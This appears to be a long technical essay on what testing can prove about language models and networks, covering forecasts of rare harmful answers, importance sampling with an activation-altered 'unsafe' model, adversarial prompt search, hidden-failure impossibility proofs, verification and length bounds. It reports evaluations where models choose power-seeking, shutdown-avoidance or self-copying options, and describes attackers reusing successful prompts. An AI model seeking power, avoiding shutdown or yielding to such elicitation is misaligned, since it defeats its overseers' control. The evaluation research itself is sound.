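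Suppose the top 1% of prompts begins at an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top 0.1% at one in ten thousand. The two scores are −2.626 and −2.220, and log S is −4.605 and −6.908. The line through these points has slope a = −5.68 and intercept b = −19.52. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so Q = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41. The forecast for the worst prompt is therefore about 1.7%. The formula with the wrong sign would give 99.6%.

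A quicker way to get the same answer is to track the exponent. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% raised the probability from 10^−6 to 10^−4, which multiplied the exponent by two thirds. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by two thirds again, giving 10^−2.67 for the worst of 10,000 and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. This forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. It would be 0.3% if the top 0.1% began at a probability about three times lower, and 6.4% if it began about three times higher.

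The line also gives a failure rate for ordinary use, with one answer to each prompt. If prompts below the top 1% contribute almost nothing, the average elicitation probability in this example is about 1.3 in a million, which means a 73% chance of at least one failure in a million uses. A tester would need millions of tests to put a limit on a rate that low with the rule of three. But more than 90% of the estimated rate comes from prompts rarer than one in a thousand, where a test set of 1,000 has almost no data. The estimate is a best guess that depends on the line staying straight, while the rule of three gives a limit that holds for any distribution of failures.

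### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line. If the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution must belong to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family. In the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a value x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. For large x this is almost exactly e^(−(x − μ)/β), so its logarithm plotted against x is nearly a straight line with slope −1/β.

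We can't tell from the theory which family fits a language model's scores. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws for training, in which the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing power used rises. Trying more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy makes the method worth trying, but it doesn't establish that the method is reliable.

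Even with the right family, log S may not be straight over the range that matters. The maxima of normally distributed scores approach a Gumbel distribution, but log S for those scores keeps bending downward, so a line fitted to a test set gives forecasts that are too high. If the tail is heavier than the line implies, the forecasts are too low.

### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 topics, all designed to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information. They measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both would answer with one fixed harmful sentence. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

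They compared the forecasts with those of a log-normal fit, which uses all the test prompts and assumes that the scores ψ follow a normal distribution. The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through ten highest | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
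| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's estimates of the highest elicitation probability were typically off by a factor of about 50, and the log-normal fit's by about 250. The line underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the line's typical error by a factor of almost five.

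Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

The forecasts were much closer for more common behaviours. In one experiment, 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant for various jobs. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of such a choice was 0.06 powers of ten, partly because these probabilities were already high and can't exceed 1.

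Another experiment, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, replaced the fixed sentence with 100 or more sampled answers per prompt and checked each answer for a keyword. In the cases where no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later prompt did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often the method raises false alarms.

All of these deployments were small enough to have been run as tests, and none was more than 900 times the size of its test set. Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic. The ten highest of 1,000 scores range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, a single factor of ten in rarity. The experiments extended the line through those scores by about two more factors of ten, while a forecast for a billion prompts would have to extend it by six.

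### Estimating the chance of any harmful answer

A model can give the same dangerous information in many different words, so the probability of one fixed sentence underestimates the risk. Sampling answers covers every wording but takes many samples when failures are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They alter a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, sample answers from this unsafe version, and have a second model judge which are harmful. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

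Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version does so 20% of the time. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which is the original model's true rate. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

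On tests of misuse, flattery and invented facts, these estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The experiments also showed that testing one answer per prompt can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

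Grading errors could account for some of that 74%. A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe answers. Such errors can also distort importance sampling. A safe answer that both versions of the model often give has a weight near 1, so wrongly flagging one such answer out of 500 would put the estimate at about 0.2%, even if the true rate is one in a million.

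The unsafe version must also fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports that if it rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original does produce, the few examples that turn up have enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable. If none turn up, the estimate is too low, and the problem can't be detected from the sample. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model instead of using a substitute, and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

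Even an accurate probability for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. This was much easier than the forecasting by Jones and colleagues, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The split was also random, so rewordings of the same request would almost always have ended up in both groups. However, these estimates could replace the fixed sentence in the line-fitting method, as Angell and colleagues suggest.

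### Prompts unlike any in the sample

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the line on real user prompts marked as toxic. They defined the elicitation probability as the chance that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

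They trace the error to several causes. When the line uses ten points, random variation in which prompts enter the test set usually makes the forecast too high. This may be why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low only 34% of the time. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. The most serious underestimates occur when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that is missing from the test set.

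Suppose one prompt in 2,000 belongs to such a kind, and half of the answers to these prompts are harmful. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores could then lie on a perfect line that forecasts 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, even though about 50 of those prompts would have an elicitation probability of 50%. Other curves have the same problem, because the sample contains no information about the missing kind. By the rule of three, a kind of prompt that doesn't appear in a random test set of 1,000 could still make up as much as 0.3% of use.

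Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its highest scores lie closer to a line. In an artificial task where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by getting worse. In a run without one, forecasts improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

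The line-fitting method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does in its production evaluations, brings the two closer together. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. The approach predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time for GPT-5 models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. It can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. By the rule of three, a tester would need 600,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate.

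Jones and colleagues also leave out users who adapt to the model. An attacker who finds a prompt with a 1.7% chance of success can send it 100 times and have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker publishes the prompt, its share of requests may rise from one in 100,000 to one in 100. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would still be right, but the expected number of failures would be far too low.

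### What searching for failures adds

Developers also search for failures deliberately, using people or programs that keep changing a prompt until the model fails. One confirmed failure disproves the claim that the model never fails. A search can also find rare kinds of prompt that a random sample misses.

When a program searches for prompts that make a model fail, the share that succeed depends on how the program chose them, so it is not the model's failure rate. If 50 of 1,000 prompts succeed, a better program would have a success rate above 5% against the same model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that such searches find where and how a model fails but do not establish how probable failure is.

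Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use. For example, if a prompt that causes a failure ends in 20 particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of drawing those tokens at random is 1 in 10^100. A search may also miss common failures by covering the wrong kind of prompt or getting stuck on a prompt that is only slightly risky.

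Eshra and colleagues estimate how often a model gives extremely long answers by combining a search with a probability calculation. Their method generates random prompts and keeps those whose answers exceed a length cut-off, set so that, say, a tenth remain. It then randomly changes those prompts, rejecting any change that brings the answer below the cut-off, and repeats the process with a higher cut-off. If 30% of the prompts reach the target length after two such rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. This probability applies only to the distribution that generated the first prompts. Eshra and colleagues build that distribution mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

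To estimate how often a discovered failure will occur in actual use, a tester has to know how common that kind of prompt is. Suppose testers find that a model gives dangerous answers to 30% of requests written in a certain style, and a company finds 20 such requests in a random million from its logs. The style then adds about six failures per million uses. Counting these requests takes much less work than running the model on all million and grading its answers, but the estimate covers only the kinds of failure that testers have already found.

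## Claims about every input: what finitely many tests can settle

Some claims allow no failures. A calculator should add every pair of numbers correctly, and a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions should never advise a turn towards the other plane. Whatever the model, random tests can show that failures are rare, but not that there are none. Suppose a model passes a million tests drawn at random from the roughly 1.1 trillion (2^40) strings of 40 bits. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below three in a million, but it could still fail on about 3.3 million inputs. A customer who happened to work with those inputs would see failures constantly.

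### A block of failures in a random place

Wu and colleagues prove that black-box tests can't rule out such failures by hiding a block of them. Number the possible inputs from 0 to 2^n − 1, where n is their length in bits. A tester makes T tests, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results, and then estimates how many inputs the model fails on. The proof goes like this:

1. Toss a coin. On heads, the tester gets a model that never fails. On tails, the tester gets a model that fails on W consecutive inputs, starting at a random place, and on no others.
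2. Until a test hits the block, the results are the same as a perfect model's, so the tester can't use them to home in on it. The chance that any of the T tests hits the block is at most about T × W/2^n.
3. If T × W is at most a quarter of 2^n, the tester misses the block at least three times in four.
4. A tester who misses the block has to give the same estimate as for a perfect model. If W = 2M + 1, no estimate is within M of both 0 and W. The estimate is therefore off by more than M at least 3/8 of the time (half of three quarters).

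With 40-bit inputs and 1,048,576 (2^20) tests, the block can contain 262,143 inputs. The tester misses the block at least 75% of the time, but the faulty model fails on only about 2.4 inputs in ten million.

The faulty model is also very simple. It only has to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers, which takes about 80 logic gates for 40-bit inputs. Limiting the model's size therefore doesn't help much, and the tester can run far more tests than there are bits in a full description of the circuit.

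Knowing the pattern of the failures would help in choosing tests. About 4.2 million tests, spaced 262,144 inputs apart, would almost always hit a block of this length. But those test inputs all end in the same 18 bits, so a model that fails only on inputs with one particular other 18-bit ending would pass every test, despite failing on 4.2 million inputs.

The theorem covers Boolean circuits whose number of gates is at least some constant times n. It holds when n is large enough and T × (2M + 1) is at most 2^(n−2). It is a worst-case result, meaning that for any testing procedure, there is some small circuit on which the procedure will often fail. It doesn't establish whether a trained network is likely to contain a hidden block, and it doesn't apply to testers who can look inside the model. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks, including transformers, but don't prove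 them. They also leave open which kinds of model allow a guarantee.

### Hidden errors in trained networks

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) proves a related result for an idealised version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A certificate is a set of test inputs such that any model in a given class that gets them all right must be right on every input. Some functions have small certificates among transformers of a fixed size. But if the class also includes transformers with one more attention head and six more internal coordinates, certifying the same functions takes exponentially many tests.

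The extra head can recognise one pattern in t chosen input bits and override the answer when that pattern appears. There are 2^t possible patterns and therefore 2^t faulty models, no two of which fail on the same input. Each test can therefore rule out at most one faulty model.

They also looked for hidden errors in networks that nobody had sabotaged. They trained 150 small transformers at each of three sizes to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. Each model had to pass two checks without an error. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers and tested, for every pair, the correct sum and every version of it with one bit wrong.

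On new pairs, 1 of the 150 models made errors with 8-bit numbers, 10 did with 10-bit numbers and 44 did with 12-bit numbers. The ten faulty 10-bit models typically made about five errors in 3.1 million questions, and no two made the same error. Someone who already knew the errors could catch all ten models with ten questions, but a tester drawing questions at random would need 3,010,601, or 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten.

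This is good evidence that ordinary training can leave errors that are very hard to find by testing. But most of the models made no errors on the new pairs, and even the faulty ones were typically right more than 99.99% of the time. The result therefore matters a great deal for claims that a model is right on every input, but it hardly affects claims about average accuracy.

### When a few tests amount to a proof

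A few tests can prove a claim about every input if the tester knows enough about the form of the model. Suppose a program should return the sum of the first n squares, which is n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, a polynomial of degree 3. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. So if the tester knows that the program computes a polynomial of degree at most 3, correct answers for four different values of n prove that it is right for every n.

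Without that limit on the degree, the four answers prove much less. A program that added n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to the correct sum would be right for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, but would return 54 instead of 30 for n = 4.

Trained networks rarely come with a useful limit of this kind. Many consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is linear within any region of inputs where the same units are active, so a few tests would determine it there. But it can have an enormous number of these regions, and a tester who sees only the outputs doesn't know where the boundaries are.

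Sorting gives a second example. A comparator network is a fixed series of steps, each of which compares the values in two fixed positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Ten different values can come in 3,628,800 orders, but a comparator network that sorts all 1,024 sequences of ten zeros and ones will sort any ten values. If a network leaves a 7 in front of a 4, we can replace every input value above 4 with 1 and every other value with 0. The network's swaps can then differ only between values that have become equal, where swapping has no effect, so it leaves a 1 in front of a 0. The same argument applies to any sorting error, so a network that fails on any input also fails on some sequence of zeros and ones.

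This proof requires that the network only compares and swaps values in fixed positions. An engineer can guarantee that by building it from comparators. There is no such guarantee for a language model that sorts lists. It could sort every list of zeros and ones but still misplace the 7 and the 4.

The parity functions mentioned earlier, which check whether certain positions contain an odd number of 1s, are even easier to test. Twenty random tests almost always expose a wrong function, and for 40-bit inputs, forty chosen tests make the result certain. Each chosen test has a single 1, in a different position, and shows whether the function counts that position.

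Both tests assume that the model computes some parity function, which a tester can partly check for a trained network. If an input z has a one wherever exactly one of the inputs x and y does, then a parity function's answer for z is odd when exactly one of its answers for x and y is odd, and even otherwise. A model that passes 99% of such checks on random x and y agrees with some parity function on at least 99% of inputs. But the other 1% could contain a hidden block, so the check supports only a claim about the average. Length bounds, which let tests on short inputs settle how the model behaves on long ones, need similar knowledge of the model. That knowledge has to come from how the model was built or from looking inside it.

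### Certificates around a tested input

One useful fact about a network's internals is its Lipschitz constant, K, which limits how quickly the output can change. Moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most K × r. For example, a network might label a picture "cat" when its output is above zero and "dog" when it is below. If the output for a tested picture is 0.5 and K is 1, every picture less than 0.5 away gets the same label. This distance, called the certified radius, is the size of the output divided by K. For more than two labels, the calculation uses the margin, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines as the top label's score minus the runner-up's.

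Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid K, but usually far too large a one. If each of 32 layers could stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5, the product would be about 430,000, and the certified radius would be almost zero. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by building networks from operations that never increase distances, so K is 1.

Their largest network has two billion parameters. On ImageNet, it labelled 57.0% of test pictures correctly, and 41.2% were both correct and certified to a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. For a version trained for a radius of 1, the corresponding figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. For a picture with 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, a common size for ImageNet, a radius of 1 allows every value to change by about 0.0026, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale.

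Each certificate covers infinitely many pictures, but all of them are nearly identical to the tested one. Networks with this guarantee are also less accurate than ordinary ones, which label more than 80% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Randomized smoothing, another method, averages a classifier's predictions over random noise, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Hu and colleagues point out that attention has no straightforward Lipschitz limit, which makes their approach hard to apply to today's language models.

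### Formal verification

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range for each input and a condition on the output. It either proves that the condition holds throughout the range, finds a counterexample or stops without an answer. The best-performing tools calculate limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. These limits can be loose. If x is between 0 and 1 and a network calculates x − x, simple range arithmetic gives limits of −1 and 1, although the result is always 0. Splitting the range of x in half and calculating each half separately narrows the limits to ±0.5, and further splits narrow them more.

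Each split can double the number of cases. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists verifying a property over all inputs as co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every network.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the problems that current verification tools compete on. They include a family of aircraft-collision networks with 13,000 parameters each. These networks have only five inputs, so a range of input values can cover a large share of the situations they might encounter. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but the properties checked for it concern small changes to the pixels of particular pictures. The two transformers among the image classifiers have at most 76,000 parameters and classify only about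 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

When a verifier succeeds, its proof covers every input in the range, so it has no sampling error. But many verification methods treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that results very close to a limit can change depending on how a computer runs the network. Someone also has to write the condition mathematically, which is easy for "the label stays the same" and very hard for "the answer is helpful".

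### Compact proofs

Testing a network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this usually takes too many calculations. A compact proof takes fewer by using an explanation of how the network works. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could run them all and compare the bounds with the true accuracy. By examining the weights, they found that the networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copy the number that gets the most.

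The intermediate proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and makes worst-case assumptions about their order. It then extends the results to other sequences. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
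| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs are weaker because the explanation they rely on leaves out small irregularities in the weights. The proofs must therefore allow for the worst way these irregularities could combine, and the possible error grows with each part of the network. Gross and colleagues regard this as a key obstacle.

A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers, so it is far from proving that the network makes no errors. With 3,000 random tests, we could typically conclude with 95% confidence that average accuracy is at least about 99.7%. The compact proof removes the remaining 5% of doubt, but the minimum it guarantees is much lower.

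*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since applied compact proofs to small transformers trained on modular addition and other group operations. Researchers have written these proofs by hand, which is the main barrier to using them on larger models.

### Bounds from compression

A developer may want a guarantee about new data when the only data available went into training. The training score is then too optimistic, because training selected the model to do well on exactly those examples. Compression bounds allow for this selection. If a code chosen before training can describe the trained model in C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

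error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where n is the number of independent training examples. The formula comes from applying Hoeffding's bound to every model the code can describe, with less allowance for models that have short descriptions. For a million examples and δ = 5%, a model that compresses to 100,000 bits has a margin of 19 percentage points. A model with a billion parameters stored at four bits each has a margin of about 3,700 points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because it guarantees nothing.

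PAC-Bayes bounds are a more general version. They replace description length with a measure of how far training moved the model from a prior, a set of probabilities assigned in advance to possible models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that many of the useful bounds cover only networks with randomised weights. It also mentions a compression-based bound of 40.9% on the ImageNet error of MobileViT, a small image classifier.

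*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first such bounds for large language models, treating each training document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) notes that there are too few documents for a tight bound unless the model is compressed so heavily that it writes poor text. It instead treats each token as an example and gives bounds for models with 70 billion parameters. But these bounds cover predictions of the next token after contexts from the training data, not performance on entirely new documents. They also apply to the compressed model, which may differ from the one people use.

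Even a bound that isn't vacuous can be very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) derives a bound from the internal features that a model uses. With 200,000 calibration samples, it guarantees that GPT-2 Small has an average loss of at most 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing at random among about 29,000 tokens that include the right one, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. The bound for the larger Gemma-2B is tighter, at 13.60 bits compared with 17.97 for random guessing.

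The same reasoning applies to a developer who tunes a prompt on 500 items. Treating every 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 as equally likely gives a margin of 47 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) tightens such bounds with more informative priors. If a prior fixed before tuning had given the chosen prompt a probability of one in a billion, the margin would fall to 15 points. Testing the finished prompt on 500 fresh items would reduce the margin to about 6 points and require no prior.

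## Inputs larger than any tested: when small cases settle large ones

Long before anyone tested language models, programmers wanted to know how long a program would take on more data than they had. Suppose a sorting program takes n log n steps to sort n items (all logarithms here are base 2), and a programmer counts the steps for lists of 2^10 to 2^14 items, or about 1,000 to 16,000. The curve n^1.12, multiplied by a suitable constant, matches the counts at both ends and stays within 1.5% of them in between. At 2^40 items, about a trillion, the program takes 40 steps per item, but the fitted curve predicts about 125.

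With timings instead of exact counts, noise would usually hide a 1.5% difference. *CASET* (2024), which describes a tool for analysing students' programs, reports a similar case with merge sort, where an n log n curve and a quadratic looked almost equally good on a graph, although their mean squared errors differed by a factor of ten. Small sizes may also show no pattern at all. Finding the largest number in a list takes time proportional to the list's length, but in *An empirical estimation for time and memory algorithm complexities* (2019) this became clear only above 100 million items. On much shorter lists, the function finished too quickly to measure.

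### Letting a proof choose the curve

*Using Finite Experiments to Study Asymptotic Performance* (McGeoch, Sanders and colleagues, 2002) explains that experiments alone can't guarantee a formula for how running time grows. It gives five rules for estimating limits on growth from measurements and proves them correct for certain families of curves. The programmer still has to know, from something other than the measurements, that the curve belongs to one of those families.

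A proof can supply that knowledge. Merge sort combines single items into sorted lists of two, then four, and so on. This takes log n rounds of at most n comparisons each, so the total is at most n log n. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs of items has to distinguish n! possible orders, and a comparison can't be sure of eliminating more than half of those that remain. Some lists therefore need at least log(n!) comparisons, or about n(log n − 1.44). For 2^40 items, merge sort's worst case must be between 38.6 and 40 comparisons per item, which rules out 125. The programmer needs measurements only to find the time per comparison.

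*On the time complexity analysis of numerical percolation threshold estimation* (2024) takes the shape of the running-time curve from a mathematical proof and fits only a constant to the measured times.

An upper limit on its own is less precise but still useful. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) notes that programs for analysing networks often have a known limit on the highest power of n in their running time, so a polynomial with unknown coefficients can describe it. Suppose a program's running time never grows faster than n³, and at n = 1,000 it matches n² to within 1%. A cubic term could account for that 1%, and at n = 1,000,000 it would be ten times as large as the quadratic term, making the running time up to 11 times the n² prediction. Without the limit, the 1% could come from a term with an even higher power, and the prediction could be wrong by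 any factor.

These proofs cover the number of steps, not the running time. A trillion items won't fit in most computers' memory, so each comparison may take longer than it did in the test.

### A pattern that held for 906 million cases

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The conjecture holds for every n from 2 to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it must fail somewhere, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest counterexample in 1980.

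After about a billion successes, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about three in a billion, but it doesn't apply here because the smallest cases are not a random sample of the larger ones.

### Length bounds

To conclude from short inputs that a model is right on inputs of every length, a tester needs a length bound. This is a length such that any model that is right on all inputs up to it must also be right on all longer ones. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, give a simple bound for finite automata, which read a string one letter at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. If the correct rule and the model under test are both automata with at most c states, the length bound is 2c − 2. The reasoning goes like this:

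1. Put the states of both automata, at most 2c in total, into two groups: those that answer yes if the string ends there and those that answer no.
2. Split any group whose members can give different answers after one more letter. Repeat for two more letters, then three, and so on.
3. If an extra letter splits no group, further letters won't either. Starting from two groups, there can be at most 2c − 2 splits.
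4. If the two automata agree on every string of up to 2c − 2 letters, their starting states are still in the same group, so they agree on all strings.

One example is the rule "at least 15 a's" for strings of the letters a and b. An automaton for this rule needs 16 states, one for each count from 0 to 14 and one for 15 or more, so the bound is 30. There are about 2.1 billion strings of up to 30 letters, and a computer could run a small program on all of them.

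If the tester uses random strings instead, their length matters. A broken model that always answers no is right on every string of up to 14 letters, because none of them can contain 15 a's. A random string of 15 letters reveals the error only if every letter is an a.

| Length of string | Chance that a random string exposes the broken model | Strings needed for a 95% chance of exposing it | Total letters |
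|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | No number is enough | – |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | About 98,000 | 1.5 million |
| 20 | 2.1% | 144 | 2,880 |
| 25 | 21% | 13 | 325 |
| 30 | 57% | 4 | 120 |

Four strings of 30 letters are therefore as useful as 98,000 strings of 15.

### Transformers that eventually get it right

Transformers don't have a short list of states, so researchers began with a weaker guarantee. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, imagine a learner that produces a series of transformers, each able to read longer inputs than the one before. For inputs of up to n symbols, the learner considers only transformers that match the correct rule on every input of up to n/2 symbols, and picks one with almost the lowest penalty for complexity.

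If a simple enough transformer-like algorithm can follow the rule at every length, the penalty stays below some limit. Only finitely many algorithms have a penalty below that limit, and each wrong one is eliminated when it eventually makes a mistake on an input that the learner checks. After all the wrong ones are eliminated, every later transformer is correct on inputs up to its full length n, twice the length that the learner checked.

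To determine which rules qualify, Huang and colleagues use a small programming language called C-RASP. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes it as the standard tool for studying what transformers like those in language models can do. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no results. For example, it can check the rule "at least 15 a's" with one count and one comparison.

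A program's depth is how many counts it nests inside one another. For instance, a program can check that brackets balance and never nest more than four levels. The number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones must stay between 0 and 4 at every position and end at 0. This program has depth two, because it counts brackets and then checks whether the counts leave this range anywhere.

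The guarantee holds for every rule that has a C-RASP program. The proof doesn't cover copying arbitrary strings or adding numbers of any length, because no sufficiently simple algorithm of the required kind can do either.

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions by training small transformers on 17 simple languages (sets of strings that follow a rule), using inputs of up to 50 symbols. The transformers handled strings of up to 150 symbols in the 13 languages that have programs in C-RASP (in an extended version that can use some information about position), but not in the other four. Because the team chose its training settings using accuracy on lengths up to 100, only lengths from 101 to 150 are a fair test. The results are still good evidence that C-RASP identifies the rules that transformers can extend to longer inputs. But the theorem gives no bound on how long the inputs must be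 to rule out every wrong algorithm.

### Bounds for one and two layers

Chen and colleagues prove bounds for small C-RASP programs. For depth one, the bound grows with the square of T, which limits the size of the numbers in the program. For a restricted kind of depth-two program, the bound grows as a power of T, and the exponent increases with the number of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that gather information from other positions).

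In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) prove that, for idealised one- and two-layer transformers, any long string has a shorter counterpart for which the model gives nearly the same output, and so does the correct rule. For example, if the model and the rule both depend only on the share of a's, a string of a million letters with 612,345 a's has nearly the same effect as a string of 1,000 letters with 612. If the model is close to correct on the short string, it must therefore be close to correct on the long one.

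This argument works for numerical outputs with a small allowed error. It doesn't show whether a model can tell that 500,001 a's are a majority of a million letters, because a tiny change in the share of a's reverses the answer.

The bounds are also too large to use with language models. One grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size, and for 50,000 tokens that factor alone is about 10^28. Izzo and colleagues point out that no bound on average error can exist if long inputs use tokens that never appear in short ones, because the new tokens could begin to appear at any length.

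### Why no algorithm can calculate a general bound

A formula for the length bound of every C-RASP program would also make it possible to decide whether two programs always give the same answer. Someone could calculate the bound from the programs' sizes and run both on every string up to that length. If the programs agreed on all those strings, they would agree on every string.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can solve that second problem for C-RASP, even for programs of depth two. No algorithm can therefore calculate the length bound either. The proof uses the known result that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. It shows how to turn any of these equations into a C-RASP program that answers yes only to strings that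 encode a solution.

Multiplication is the hard part. The string encoding 3 × 2 = 6 contains three x's followed by two blocks of three z's, with markers between the blocks. The program compares running counts to check that each block has as many z's as there are x's, so the total number of z's must be the product. An algorithm that could tell whether any two programs always give the same answer could compare this one with a program that always answers no. It would then show whether the equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do for every equation.

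Programs of any given size still have a finite length bound, because there are only finitely many of them. But as the size increases, the bound eventually grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The same is true of transformers with two or more layers if they don't round the numbers inside attention. A tester who knows more about a particular program than its size may still be able to find a bound for it.

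### What rounding changes

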